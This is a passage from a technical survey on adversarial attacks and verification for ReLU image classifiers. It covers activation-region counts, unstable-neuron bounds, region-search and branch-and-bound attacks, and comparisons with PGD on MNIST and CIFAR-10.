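Few of the conditions hold for practical image classifiers. The assumption about clusters implies that a linear classifier can separate the two labels almost perfectly, but linear classifiers do badly on CIFAR-10. The inequality also requires a large d. For 100 perpendicular clusters, d must be about 44,000 even with σ = 1/√d, which leaves almost no variation within a cluster. With σ = 1, even two clusters require d to be about 1.4 million. Frei and colleagues expect the result to hold for many more clusters than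 their proof allows.

The result about KKT points applies to networks in which multiplying all the weights by any factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Deep networks with biases in every layer generally lack this property. *ImpMIA* (2025) uses the KKT conditions to identify a network's training examples, and reports that the conditions also work in practice for other architectures.

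Practical networks may also stop training far from the limit that the KKT theorems describe, because convergence can be very slow. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) proves that, in a network with two neurons and two training examples, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example approaches its final value at a rate of only 1/ln t after t steps. Halving the remaining gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The proof of feature averaging avoids this problem because it applies after a finite training time.

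Li and colleagues tested feature averaging on real images in simplified settings. They first merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and retrained the last layers of a ResNet18 network. The new weight vectors were about equally similar to all five classes in their group, whereas training on all ten labels gave vectors that each matched one class. However, the earlier layers had already learned to separate the ten classes, which made the data resemble the theory's clusters. They then trained ResNet18 networks from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Networks trained on ten labels resisted PGD better on the two-label task than those trained on two. This agrees with the theory, but more detailed labels could also improve robustness for other reasons.

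In Min and Vidal's experiments on MNIST, with odd and even digits as the two labels, larger values of p made the network more robust to Auto-PGD, but its neurons did not learn individual digits. Larger values also helped on the ordinary ten-digit task, where the labels have no known subclasses to average. At least part of the gain must therefore have another cause.

The linear classifier differs most from the ImageNet results in the length of the perturbations. In the linear classifier, the shortest perturbation for every input lies along z, so a universal perturbation need not be longer than one made for a single cluster centre. On ImageNet, universal perturbations were roughly 30 times as long as typical image-specific ones.

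## How many activation patterns an attack can reach

The two-neuron network in the previous section has at most four activation patterns, so an attack can try them all with a few restarts. Practical networks have thousands of neurons, and an attack on them visits far fewer patterns than the neurons could form. N neurons allow 2^N conceivable patterns, some of which occur in the perturbation ball, and the attack visits some of those. In the toy model from the first section, four patterns are conceivable, three occur in the ball, and the run that starts at 0.3 visits one.

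### How many regions a network has

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches between on and off along a flat boundary: a point if there is one input, a line if there are two, and a hyperplane if there are more. N such boundaries in general position divide an n-dimensional space into

Σ C(N, i), summed from i = 0 to n,

regions, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i boundaries out of N. For the toy model this gives 1 + 2 = 3. The table shows the number of regions for 96 neurons.

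| Dimensions | Activation regions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 97 |
| 2 | 4,657 |
| 3 | 147,537 |
| 10 | about 1.3 × 10¹³ |
| 96 or more | 2⁹⁶, about 7.9 × 10²⁸ |

When N is much larger than n, the sum is close to Nⁿ/n!. When N is no larger than n, the sum is exactly 2^N, and every pattern occurs somewhere.

In deeper networks, the boundary of a later neuron bends where it crosses the boundary of an earlier one. This can create many more regions, and the maximum grows exponentially with depth. Hanin and Rolnick proved that the average does not. For a network with random weights and biases, the expected number of activation regions in an n-dimensional cube, divided by the cube's volume, is at most

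(TN)ⁿ/n! if N ≥ n, and 2^N if N ≤ n.

The number T depends on how steeply the neurons respond to the input and how concentrated their biases are. The theorem assumes that both stay bounded, that the weights and biases have continuous distributions, that no two connections share a weight, and that the cube is larger than a minimum size.

In a network with one input, a region ends wherever some neuron's input crosses that neuron's threshold. Since the threshold is random, the neuron's input can cross it many times only by swinging repeatedly over a wide range, which takes large gradients. With moderate gradients, each neuron contributes a roughly constant number of boundaries per unit of length, whichever layer it is in, so the total along a line is proportional to N.

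Training could increase the gradients or tune the biases until this argument fails, so Hanin and Rolnick counted regions while training small networks. On planes through the origin and two MNIST images, the number started near N²/2, fell slightly and then recovered. They also trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons on MNIST with some of the labels randomised, since memorising random labels should favour a more complicated function. The number of regions along a line stayed within a small factor of the predicted 96. When the same architecture memorised random points in a plane, the number of regions in the plane rose by only a small factor from about 4,600.

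These counts are all for lines and planes. Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020) point out in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* that the bound is exponential in the smaller of the input dimension and the number of neurons. A straight attack step is one-dimensional, so it should cross few boundaries. The bound is much weaker for the ball around an image, which has as many dimensions as the image has pixel values. With 96 neurons and 784 pixels, it allows all 2⁹⁶ patterns. A single hidden layer of 10,000 neurons on CIFAR-10 images would have about 10²⁶⁷⁷ regions, which is a minute share of the 10³⁰¹⁰ conceivable patterns but still far more than any search could visit.

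The bound may also be too low for the path of an attack, because it averages over networks for a fixed line, whereas an attack uses the weights to choose its direction. Sotoudeh and Thakur found more linear pieces in adversarial directions, which fits this explanation. The theorem does not cover convolutional networks, because they reuse the same weights across the image, although Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result to hold.

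### Unstable neurons in one perturbation ball

A different calculation gives an upper limit on the number of patterns around a particular image. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's input across the ball. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on. If u is at most 0, it is always off. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, meaning it may be on for some inputs in the ball and off for others.

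The simplest way to find l and u is interval arithmetic:

1. A first-layer neuron with weights w and bias b receives w · x + b from the original image. If each pixel can change by ε, this value can rise or fall by ε Σ |w_i|.
2. The neuron's output then lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u).
3. For the lower bound of a neuron in the next layer, combine the smallest outputs with its positive weights and the largest outputs with its negative weights. For the upper bound, do the opposite.
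4. Repeat for each later layer.

The bounds are exact in the first layer, where the pixels vary independently. In later layers they are often too wide, because interval arithmetic treats the neurons' outputs as independent even though they depend on the same pixels. Suppose an attacker can choose d between −1 and 1, and two neurons output ReLU(d + 2) and ReLU(d + 1.5). The first output is always 0.5 larger than the second, so a later neuron that receives their difference minus 0.2 always gets 0.3 and is on. But interval arithmetic combines the lowest value of one output with the highest value of the other, which puts the later neuron's input between −1.7 and 2.3 and labels the neuron unstable.

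Linear programming gives tighter bounds but takes longer, so Tjeng and colleagues use it only for neurons that interval arithmetic leaves undecided. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues measured how much interval arithmetic overestimates the number of unstable neurons. In the third layer of their MNIST networks, the overestimate was up to 128.5% for plain interval arithmetic and 36.8% for an improved version. In the first two layers, the improved version's overestimate was less than 0.4%.

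All inputs in the ball share the same states for the stable neurons, so their patterns can differ only in the U unstable ones, which gives at most 2^U patterns. *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (Zhu, Lin and Tang, 2020) proves this limit and computes it for balls defined by Euclidean distance. Its method adds up the slopes of all neurons that are certain to stay linear across the ball before multiplying by the radius. In the example above, the two slopes cancel, so the method correctly finds that the later neuron is stable.

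The true number of patterns can be far below the limit. Fifty unstable neurons with parallel boundaries produce only 51 patterns, because moving across the ball switches them in a fixed order. Fifty unstable neurons that each depend on a different pixel produce all 2⁵⁰, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵.

### Local counts on real networks

Tjeng and colleagues showed that a large fraction of neurons were stable, even in networks with more than 100,000 neurons. The unstable neurons can still allow a vast number of patterns. Xiao and colleagues trained an MNIST network with about 278 unstable neurons at ε = 0.1, which allows up to 5 × 10⁸³ patterns. They then added a penalty to the training loss, −tanh(1 + ul), which is lower when a neuron's two bounds, u and l, have the same sign. This reduced the number of unstable neurons to about 101 and the maximum number of patterns to 2.5 × 10³⁰.

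Zhu and colleagues tracked the limit during training on a much smaller problem. Their networks had two or three hidden layers and learned to tell the digits 0 and 4 apart in MNIST images shrunk to 6 × 6 pixels. They computed the limit for balls of radius 0.4 around 1,000 training images, 1,000 test images and two sets of random images. For all of these, the limit fell during the first several epochs (passes through the training data) and then rose. It tended to be higher around training images than around arbitrary inputs, so random inputs may be a poor guide to the regions an attack encounters. Some of the differences could come from how loose the limit is, except where no neuron is unstable, because the ball then lies within a single region.

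Other researchers avoid counting every region. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) calls the full count intractable and instead bounds how many regions the data points occupy. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) measures the density of activation boundaries near the data, averaged over small changes to the weights. These measures allow comparisons between networks, but they do not give the number of patterns in a particular ball.

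### Ten thousand points and 10¹⁵ possible patterns

An attack with 100 runs of 100 steps evaluates the model at 101 points per run, including the start, so it can visit at most 10,100 patterns. If the ball has 13 unstable neurons, it contains at most 8,192 patterns, and the attack could conceivably visit them all. With 14 unstable neurons the limit is 16,384, which is more than the number of points. With 50, there are about 110 billion possible patterns for each point. Gowal and colleagues used 1,800 runs of 1,000 steps on MNIST, which evaluate about 1.8 million points per image, but 21 unstable neurons allow more patterns than that.

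The limit of 2⁵⁰ is an upper bound on the number of patterns in the ball, so we can't conclude that the 100 runs covered one part in 110 billion of them. If the fifty boundaries are parallel, there are only 51 patterns, and the attack may have visited them all. The regions also differ in size, so a small share of the patterns could account for most of the ball.

The share of patterns visited also does not measure the share of errors an attack has found. Many regions contain no errors. Others, like the leftmost region of the toy model, contain both inputs the model gets right and inputs it gets wrong, so visiting one point does not rule out an error elsewhere in the region. Neuron coverage scores, which record which individual neurons a set of inputs has turned on, are easier to compute but ignore most combinations of neurons. For small networks, some algorithms can check the regions one by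 one.

### Why neighbouring patterns often behave alike

The number of patterns matters less if they all have nearly the same gradient. In thousands of dimensions, an unrelated direction is almost perpendicular to the input x, so moving x by 5% of its length in that direction rotates it by arctan(0.05), or 2.9°. A first-layer neuron with random weights and no bias changes state only if its boundary falls between the old and new directions of x. Since the boundary is equally likely to lie at any angle, the probability is 2.9/180, or about 1.6%. In a layer of 1,000 such neurons, about 16 change state.

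How much this alters the gradient depends on the network. Bubeck and colleagues study networks with k hidden neurons and the output

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ a_j ReLU(w_j · x),

where each a_j is +1 or −1 at random and each w_j is a random vector of length about 1. The gradient is the sum of a_j w_j over the neurons that are on, divided by √k. About half of the neurons are on, so its squared length is about 1/2. If a share p of the neurons changes state, the gradient changes by a vector of squared length about p, because the random terms are nearly perpendicular. The relative change is therefore √(2p).

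| Length of perturbation relative to input | Neurons that change state | Change in gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | 11% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 18% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 25% |

For a CIFAR-10 image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, moving every value by 8/255 produces a perturbation about 6% as long as the image. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, a perturbation can be 8.4 units long, while a typical image is about 9.2 units long. An unrelated perturbation of that length would change the state of about 24% of the neurons. This may partly explain why restarts matter more on MNIST.

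### One gradient step in random networks

These figures describe one direction chosen without looking at the weights. An attacker does look at the weights, so Bubeck and colleagues had to show that the gradient changes little in every direction at once. Their theorem for ReLU networks takes a fixed input of length √d and any allowed failure probability γ between 0 and 1. It assumes that

k ≥ C₁ d ln² d and d/ln d ≥ C₂ ln⁴ k ln(1/γ),

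where C₁, C₂ and the other C's below are constants. Then, with probability at least 1 − γ, f(x) and f(x + η∇f(x)) have opposite signs for a step size of C₃√ln(1/γ), taken in the direction that reduces |f|. The length of the step is at most C₄√ln(1/γ), which does not grow with d.

The proof covers the neighbourhood of x with a fine grid and shows that the gradient is almost the same at every grid point as at x. Between neighbouring grid points, at most 4d neurons change state. The theorem requires the network to have many more than 4d neurons, so these changes have little effect on the gradient. The output is therefore nearly linear along the step, even though the step crosses many activation boundaries.

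In Bubeck and colleagues' experiments with random networks, a gradient step changed the output's sign for every input tested once the input dimension d and the number of hidden neurons k were both above 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way but needed larger d and k. The proof would also work with a step along Σ a_j w_j, which treats every neuron as on and is the same for all inputs. An attacker can therefore find an error in these networks without knowing the activation pattern.

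*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the result to any fixed depth, provided the narrowest layer is not too narrow compared with the widest. The required step is still of order 1/√d relative to the input, but the constant grows exponentially with depth. If the depth grows quickly enough with d, a random network's output can be almost constant, so there are no nearby errors to find. The paper leaves open whether networks stay nearly linear after training.

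### Near-linearity after training

Melamed and colleagues tested near-linearity on two robust classifiers, one for ImageNet and one for CIFAR-100. They moved each test image in 100 equal steps to a distance typical of attacks, and measured how much the gradient changed relative to its original length. In random directions, it changed very little. Along the gradient, each step changed it only slightly, but the changes added up to a larger total. For several attacked images, the logits stayed close to the straight lines predicted from the original image. The logits changed less linearly for an image that AutoAttack had failed on, and Melamed and colleagues suspect that the network is less linear around such images. If so, the linear approximation is least reliable for the errors that attacks are most likely to miss.

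The ImageNet classifier has 49 times as many input values as the CIFAR-100 one, but the average total change was nearly the same. This result, which Melamed and colleagues take as support for near-linearity, is weak evidence for it because the theory predicts that the change shrinks as the dimension grows. The two classifiers also differed in architecture, training and perturbation size.

They also prove near-linearity for trained two-layer networks with a smooth activation function, when the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace. The proof covers only input changes perpendicular to that subspace, where training leaves the random initial weights unchanged. Sotoudeh and Thakur measured large gradient changes, so practical networks are not always nearly linear. Even a network that is nearly linear across most of a ball can have a rare activation pattern with a very different gradient, such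 as one in which the extra neuron for cluster 7 from the previous section is on.

### Sensitive directions without a search

If a network is nearly linear around an image, a single pass through the network should reveal much of what an attack would find. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) tests this for small perturbations on MNIST.

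Their method replaces each ReLU layer with a projection. If z is the vector of inputs to the layer, then

ReLU(z) = (I − vvᵀ) z,

where I is the identity matrix and v is a vector of length 1 pointing along ReLU(z) − z. For z = (3, −4, −3), ReLU(z) − z is (0, 4, 3) and v is (0, 0.8, 0.6). Subtracting the part of z along v leaves (3, 0, 0), as it should. The vector v shows which neurons are off, but also how negative their inputs are, so it contains more information than the activation pattern.

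Substituting this into a network with L weight layers splits it into two parts. One is the network with every ReLU removed. The other is a correction that responds to changes in the input along at most L − 1 directions, if the vectors v are held fixed. For ReLU layer ℓ, the direction is

ψ_ℓ = W₁ᵀ ⋯ W_ℓᵀ (ReLU(z_ℓ) − z_ℓ).

This method passes what the ReLU layer added back to the image through the transposed weights, without needing a gradient with respect to the image. After Johnson and Rim rewrote the max-pooling layers of the study's convolutional network as ReLU layers, the network had seven directions in a space of 784 dimensions.

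AutoAttack succeeded on 28.01% of test images with perturbations up to 10% as long as the image. When Johnson and Rim removed the part of each perturbation that lay along the seven directions, the success rate fell to 9.20%. Removing seven random directions lowered it only to 25.42%. The seven directions clearly matter, but they may not contain most of each perturbation. Seven random directions contain on average less than 1% of a perturbation's squared length, yet removing them undid about 9% of the successes. Many perturbations must therefore have only just changed the label, so losing a small but useful part could be enough to undo them.

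The seven directions were also much weaker when used alone. Moving each image along them one at a time, by up to 30% of its length, caused errors on 7.79% of images, compared with 1.88% for random directions. AutoAttack caused errors on far more images while moving them at most a third as far. One likely reason is that it can combine directions and aim for a particular wrong label, whereas the seven directions depend only on where the network is sensitive. They also leave out the part of the network without ReLUs, which can have sensitive directions of its own.

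Johnson and Rim used the same expansion to train a network, penalising large changes to its output instead of searching for adversarial examples. The table compares this network's accuracy under AutoAttack with that of an ordinary network and one trained against 40-step PGD.

| Maximum length of perturbation relative to image | Ordinary training | Householder training | 40-step PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
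| 1% | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.20% |
| 2% | 98.63% | 98.97% | 99.02% |
| 10% | 71.47% | 88.47% | 93.69% |
| 15% | 17.54% | 60.33% | 76.03% |

The two robust networks perform almost equally well at perturbation sizes of 1% and 2%, but this is weak evidence for the method because even the ordinary network resists nearly all attacks that small. The gap at larger sizes is more informative. Johnson and Rim attribute it to perturbations crossing so many activation boundaries that a description based on the original image is no longer accurate, whereas PGD recomputes the gradient as it crosses them.

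## Searching region by region for what gradient attacks miss

PGD recomputes the gradient at every step, but each gradient describes only the activation region that the attack is in. The activation pattern defines this region through one linear inequality per hidden neuron, which keeps the input on the same side of that neuron's boundary. The logits are also linear inside the region, so finding the smallest change that causes an error there is a convex optimisation problem. A solver can find that change with certainty, or prove that the region contains no error.

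In the toy model from the first section, solving three such problems, one for each region, gives a complete answer that does not depend on a starting point. The margin stays at 1 in the middle region and never falls below 0.2 in the right-hand one. In the left-hand region it reaches zero at d = −0.85, so no smaller change can cause an error. Real networks have far too many regions to solve one by one, so an attack must either pick a few of them or rule out many at once.

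### Sampling regions near the decision boundary

Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, took the first approach. Suppose that the logits in some region are Vx + a. For correct label y and wrong label t, their attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to (V_t − V_y) · (x + δ) + a_t − a_y ≥ 0,

where x + δ must stay inside the region and remain a valid image. With Euclidean length this is a quadratic program, and with a per-pixel limit it is a linear one. The attack proceeds as follows:

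1. Find an adversarial image with DeepFool and move it back towards the original until it reaches the decision boundary.
2. Pick a random point near the best adversarial image so far and read its activation pattern.
3. If the region is new, find the smallest adversarial change inside it, and keep the result if it beats the best so far.
4. Repeat for up to 1,531 regions.

The attack also samples around up to ten other adversarial images whose changes are at most 1.5 times as large as the best one's, which helps it leave a poor area. Croce and Hein sample random points because the best solution usually lies where many neuron boundaries meet, and too many regions adjoin that point to check them all.

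The first tests of the attack used two MNIST networks with 50 and 65 hidden neurons, small enough for an exact method to compute the shortest possible perturbation. The attack found that perturbation for all 50 test images. The Carlini and Wagner attack, which uses gradients to reduce the perturbation's length and a logit margin together, produced perturbations that were on average 3% and 7% longer than necessary on the two networks, and 45% longer in the worst case.

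Croce and Hein then attacked 18 fully connected networks with one, five or ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. They trained some with adversarial examples and some without, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or a 43-class set of German traffic signs. On 16 of the networks, the Carlini–Wagner perturbations were 1.3% to 9.0% longer on average.

The averages hide large differences in both directions. For one MNIST image, the Carlini–Wagner perturbation was 27% as long as the one from the region search. On another MNIST network, Croce and Hein took the 79 images, out of 1,000, on which their attack had done clearly worse than the gradient attack, and ran it six more times from its own previous result. It then did better than the gradient attack on 24 of them. The search can still get stuck in local optima even though it solves each region exactly, because it looks for the next region close to the best image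 so far.

### From 10,000 neurons to 2.9 million

The first version had to write out all the inequalities of a region, which takes too much memory for a large network. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, avoided this with a solver that needs only forward and backward passes through the network. It also computes a lower bound on the length of the perturbation and abandons a region once this bound exceeds the shortest length found so far. The new version ran about a thousand times as fast and could attack a network with 2.9 million neurons.

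The attack also starts from different points. For each of the wrong labels with the highest logits, it takes the closest training image with that label and moves that image towards the target image until it reaches the decision boundary. It then examines 400 or 500 regions from each starting point.

The table shows selected robust accuracies on 500 test images, with limits on the Euclidean length of the perturbation. PGD used 10,000 random restarts of 40 steps each, and the Carlini–Wagner attack used 100,000 steps.

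| Network | Limit | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 1.5 | 10.6% | 8.8% | 7.8% |
| MNIST, trained against Euclidean attacks | 2.5 | 36.6% | 46.4% | 41.6% |
| MNIST, trained against per-pixel attacks | 2.0 | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
| Traffic signs, trained against per-pixel attacks | 1.25 | 13.0% | 11.4% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Euclidean attacks | 1.25 | 30.2% | 11.4% | 12.4% |
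| CIFAR-10, trained against per-pixel attacks | 1.0 | 33.2% | 22.8% | 22.8% |

The 50-point gap in the third row is for the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues published as a challenge. PGD evaluated about 400,000 points for each image, while the region search examined at most 2,500 regions, so the gap is not due to the region search trying more activation patterns.

The thresholds in the network's first layer, which set the gradient to zero for many dark pixels, probably explain much of the gap. A Euclidean limit of 2 allows four pixels to change from black to white, which can take them over any threshold, but a zero gradient gives PGD no signal to brighten them. The region search starts from an image of a different digit, where many of the relevant pixels are already bright. Croce and colleagues did not separate the effect of these starting points from that of solving each region exactly.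 The result is compatible with the network's robust accuracy of about 88% under the per-pixel limit, because the Euclidean limit allows different changes.

On CIFAR-10, the region search beat PGD by a wide margin at the larger limits but did no better than the Carlini–Wagner attack. The gradients of these networks were therefore informative, but PGD used them poorly with its step size fixed at a quarter of the limit. The region search was sometimes weaker than PGD. In the second row, its robust accuracy is 5 points higher than PGD's, so it missed errors on at least 25 of the 500 images.

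Croce and colleagues used 100 images to test the largest network, the CIFAR-10 challenge network of Mądry and colleagues. At four of five limits on perturbation size, accuracy under PGD with 1,000 restarts was within one percentage point of accuracy under the region search. At the largest limit, accuracy fell to 15% under PGD and 12% under the region search. The region search was also slower. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network, it took 150 hours for 500 images, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took 55 hours and PGD took 18 hours for a single limit.

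### Covering every region with branch and bound

A search that samples regions can find errors but cannot prove that none exist. Tjeng and colleagues instead describe the whole network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Take an unstable neuron whose input z lies between l and u across the perturbation ball. Its output y must satisfy

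y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua and y ≤ z − l(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1.

These constraints force y to be 0 when a is 0 and to equal z when a is 1, so a represents the neuron's state. Stable neurons need no such variable. A solver then searches the ball for an input that gives a wrong label a higher logit than the correct one. With enough time, it either finds such an input or proves that there is none.

The solver avoids trying every activation pattern by using branch and bound. It first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which replaces the bend of the ReLU with the looser condition

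y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The problem is now a linear program, and its solution gives a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the whole ball is free of errors. Otherwise, the solver picks an unstable neuron, creates one branch where it is on and another where it is off, and computes a new bound for each.

The toy model needs a single split. The looser conditions allow the first neuron to output up to (d + 1)/2 and the second up to 0.2(1 − d), so the margin is at least

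1 − 0.4(d + 1) − 0.8(1 − d) = −0.2 + 0.4d.

This bound is lowest at d = −1, where it is −0.6, so an error is possible. If the second neuron is off, d is at least −0.6 and the new bound is 0.2, which rules out errors in two activation regions. If the second neuron is on, d is at most −0.6 and the first neuron must be off. The model is then linear, and the solver finds the error at d = −1. If the steep slope were 2 instead of 4, the first bound would be 0.2 for every d, which would prove the model robust without a split.

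Verifiers differ in how they choose the neuron to split. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) describes a rule that picks the split estimated to raise the lower bound the most. It also explains that splitting the range of an input pixel instead often works badly for large networks, because there are many more unstable neurons than pixels. *Learning to Split* (2025) describes how the verifier avoids some splits by recalculating the bounds on the remaining neurons after each split, since any neurons that have become stable don't need to be split.

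Together, these reductions can make a vast number of patterns manageable. One of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks had about 121 unstable neurons per image, which allow up to 2.7 × 10³⁶ patterns. The solver explored an average of two branches per image, and none for over 95% of images.

### How many errors PGD missed

An attack gives an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, because each adversarial example proves that the model fails on an image. A verifier gives a lower bound by proving that the model withstands every allowed change to certain images. The difference between the bounds is the share of images for which neither method succeeds in time.

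Tjeng and colleagues stopped the solver after 20 minutes per image. Their results are shares of the test set that the network misclassifies under attack, including images it misclassifies without one. In the table, "certified" training minimises a provable upper bound on the worst loss in the ball, and "adversarial" training uses PGD. The true error lies between the values in the last two columns, which are equal where the solver reached an answer for every image.

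| Network and training | ε | PGD error | Error found by solver | Upper limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 2.62% | 2.73% | 2.74% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 4.38% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 4.10% | 4.21% | 7.21% |
| MNIST, two hidden layers, adversarial | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 9.74% |
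| MNIST, one hidden layer, certified | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36% | 30.81% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 10.68% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 19.70% | 24.12% | 24.19% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 25.79% |
| MNIST, small convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 48.98% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 48.23% | 49.84% | 50.20% |
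| CIFAR-10, residual, certified | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29% | 77.60% |

The solver found an error on every image where PGD did, and on some where PGD did not. These figures include images that were misclassified before any attack, which makes the differences at ε = 0.1 look small and PGD look better than it was. On the small certified network at ε = 0.1, 1.89% of images were wrong before any attack, and an attacker could turn another 2.49% into errors. PGD found 89% of those attackable images. On the networks trained for larger balls, it found 82% at ε = 0.2, 79% at ε = 0.3 and 57% at ε = 0.4.

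PGD missed errors mainly when the smallest adversarial change was close to ε. Tjeng and colleagues attribute this to the size of the basin from which PGD can reach an error. Errors that begin well inside the ε-ball tend to occupy much of it, so many starting points lead to them, whereas few lead to errors that begin just inside its edge. A training method could therefore make a network appear robust to PGD by pushing its nearest errors outwards to just under ε.

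PGD had only one random start per image in this analysis, so restarts would have found some of the errors it missed. The strongest gradient attacks would therefore miss fewer errors than these figures show.

### Images that strong attacks could not break

In *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran three attacks on 10,000 test images for each of eight networks: PGD with a separate target for each wrong label, PGD with diversified starting points, and AutoAttack. Both versions of PGD used 1,000 steps and 500 restarts. They then used α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier, to try to prove that the remaining images were robust. Six of the networks each had between 47 and 1,207 hard images, which the attacks could not break and the verifier could not prove robust.

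Ordinary verifiers are poorly suited to finding errors on such images. They usually split the branch with the worst bound first, which produces a wide, shallow tree, while an adversarial example appears only once nearly all the neurons are fixed. The new method, BaB-Attack, goes deep in a few places instead:

1. It splits eight neurons at a time, which divides each branch into 256. The verifier computes a lower bound on the margin in all of them at once on a graphics processor.
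2. BaB-Attack discards the branches with positive bounds, since they contain no errors. It then samples from the others, favouring those with the lowest bounds, and splits them again. This is a beam search.
3. It hands promising branches to a mixed-integer solver before all the neurons are fixed. The solver has fewer neurons left to decide than in the original problem.

BaB-Attack also uses failed attempts from attacks that need less compute. It keeps a pool of near misses, which are inputs on which PGD brought the margin close to zero without changing the label. If a neuron has the same state in all of them, the method can fix it in that state and shrink the search. A second search starts from the activation pattern of one near miss and frees only the neurons whose states differ across the pool. The solver then looks for the best combination of states for the freed neurons.

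The table gives the bracket for each network before and after BaB-Attack. Networks A and B classify MNIST images with ε = 0.3, and the others classify CIFAR-10 images with ε = 2/255.

| Network | Proved robust | Unbroken by the first three attacks | Unbroken after BaB-Attack | Hard images broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.71% | 82.18% | 81.98% | 20 of 47 |
| B | 67.46% | 73.62% | 73.30% | 32 of 616 |
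| C | 47.48% | 48.99% | 48.96% | 3 of 151 |
| D | 49.65% | 52.30% | 52.29% | 1 of 265 |
| E | 44.35% | 53.49% | 53.43% | 6 of 914 |
| F | 9.00% | 21.07% | 20.81% | 26 of 1,207 |

BaB-Attack broke 88 of the 3,200 hard images. A standard mixed-integer solver broke 56 and took up to 18 times as long per success. The best of the other attacks that Zhang and colleagues tried, Square Attack with extra queries and restarts, broke seven.

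The first three attacks had already broken 13,430 images on these networks, so the 88 additional successes are less than 1% of the known total. This suggests that strong attacks on the input miss few errors here, but 3,112 images remain undecided. Some may have errors that no method has found, and others may be robust even though the verifier could not prove it. Network F has the widest bracket, 12 percentage points, and BaB-Attack narrowed it by only a quarter of a point.

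Searching around the near misses contributed more than the beam search. On network B, the beam search alone broke 6 images. Adding the search around near misses raised this to 31, and fixing the neurons whose states were the same in all the near misses added one more. Many of the errors that PGD missed on this network were therefore close to points it had reached, differing from them only in neurons whose states varied among the near misses. This is encouraging for gradient attacks, although a search that starts from near misses will find such errors more easily than others.

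The other two networks came from Tjeng and colleagues' experiments, and they show how much of the original gap came from weak PGD. On the small CIFAR-10 network, the earlier PGD had caused errors on 909 correctly classified images. The three stronger attacks succeeded on 1,071, and the verifier proved all the remaining correctly classified images robust, so the earlier PGD had missed 162 vulnerable images. On the residual network, the stronger attacks raised the count from 359 to 463, with one image left undecided.

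These two networks had certified training, which makes them easier to verify and may make them easier to attack thoroughly. The later study did not include the MNIST networks with the largest gaps in Tjeng and colleagues' table, so it is unknown how far stronger attacks would have narrowed those gaps.

### Following a slope towards another pattern

Giving the gradient some information about neighbouring regions takes less computation than branch and bound. In *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks*, Yu and Gao (2024) do this by treating each neuron's state as a variable that the attack can change. This variable, η, lies between 0 and 1, and values above one half mean "on". A smooth function of η replaces the neuron's on–off switch, so the attack can calculate how the loss would change if the neuron were more or less active.

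The attack changes the image and all the η values together. There may be no image that produces the chosen states, so Yu and Gao add a penalty for each neuron whose η differs from its actual state. The penalty grows with the image's distance from the neuron's boundary, so it pulls the image towards the boundary and η back towards the actual state. If switching a neuron would help enough, the image crosses into the new region, even when the gradient in its current region points elsewhere. The attack also adds random noise to the η values when their gradients become small.

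On a normally trained MNIST network, PGD succeeded on 96.78% of images at ε = 0.2. On an adversarially trained one, PGD succeeded on 4.92% and the new attack on 27.93%. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the two attacks performed similarly against normally trained networks, and the new attack's advantage was again larger against robust networks where Yu and Gao tested them.

Stronger versions of PGD might close much of this 23-point gap. Yu and Gao compared their attack only with the one-step attack and plain PGD on cross-entropy. They ran PGD until it converged, so more steps would not have helped. But other starting points, a margin loss or a separate run targeting each wrong label could have. For one defence described earlier, 20 diversified starts lowered accuracy by 17 points more than 20 uniform ones.

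The 23-point gap at ε = 0.2 is another reason to suspect the PGD baseline. In Tjeng and colleagues' table, PGD missed about 1 percentage point of errors at that ε and about 10 at ε = 0.4. A gap of 23 points suggests either a weak PGD set-up or a network whose gradients are unusually uninformative. If the gradients are uninformative, restarts may not be enough. On the MNIST challenge network, PGD was still 50 points behind the region search after 10,000 restarts.

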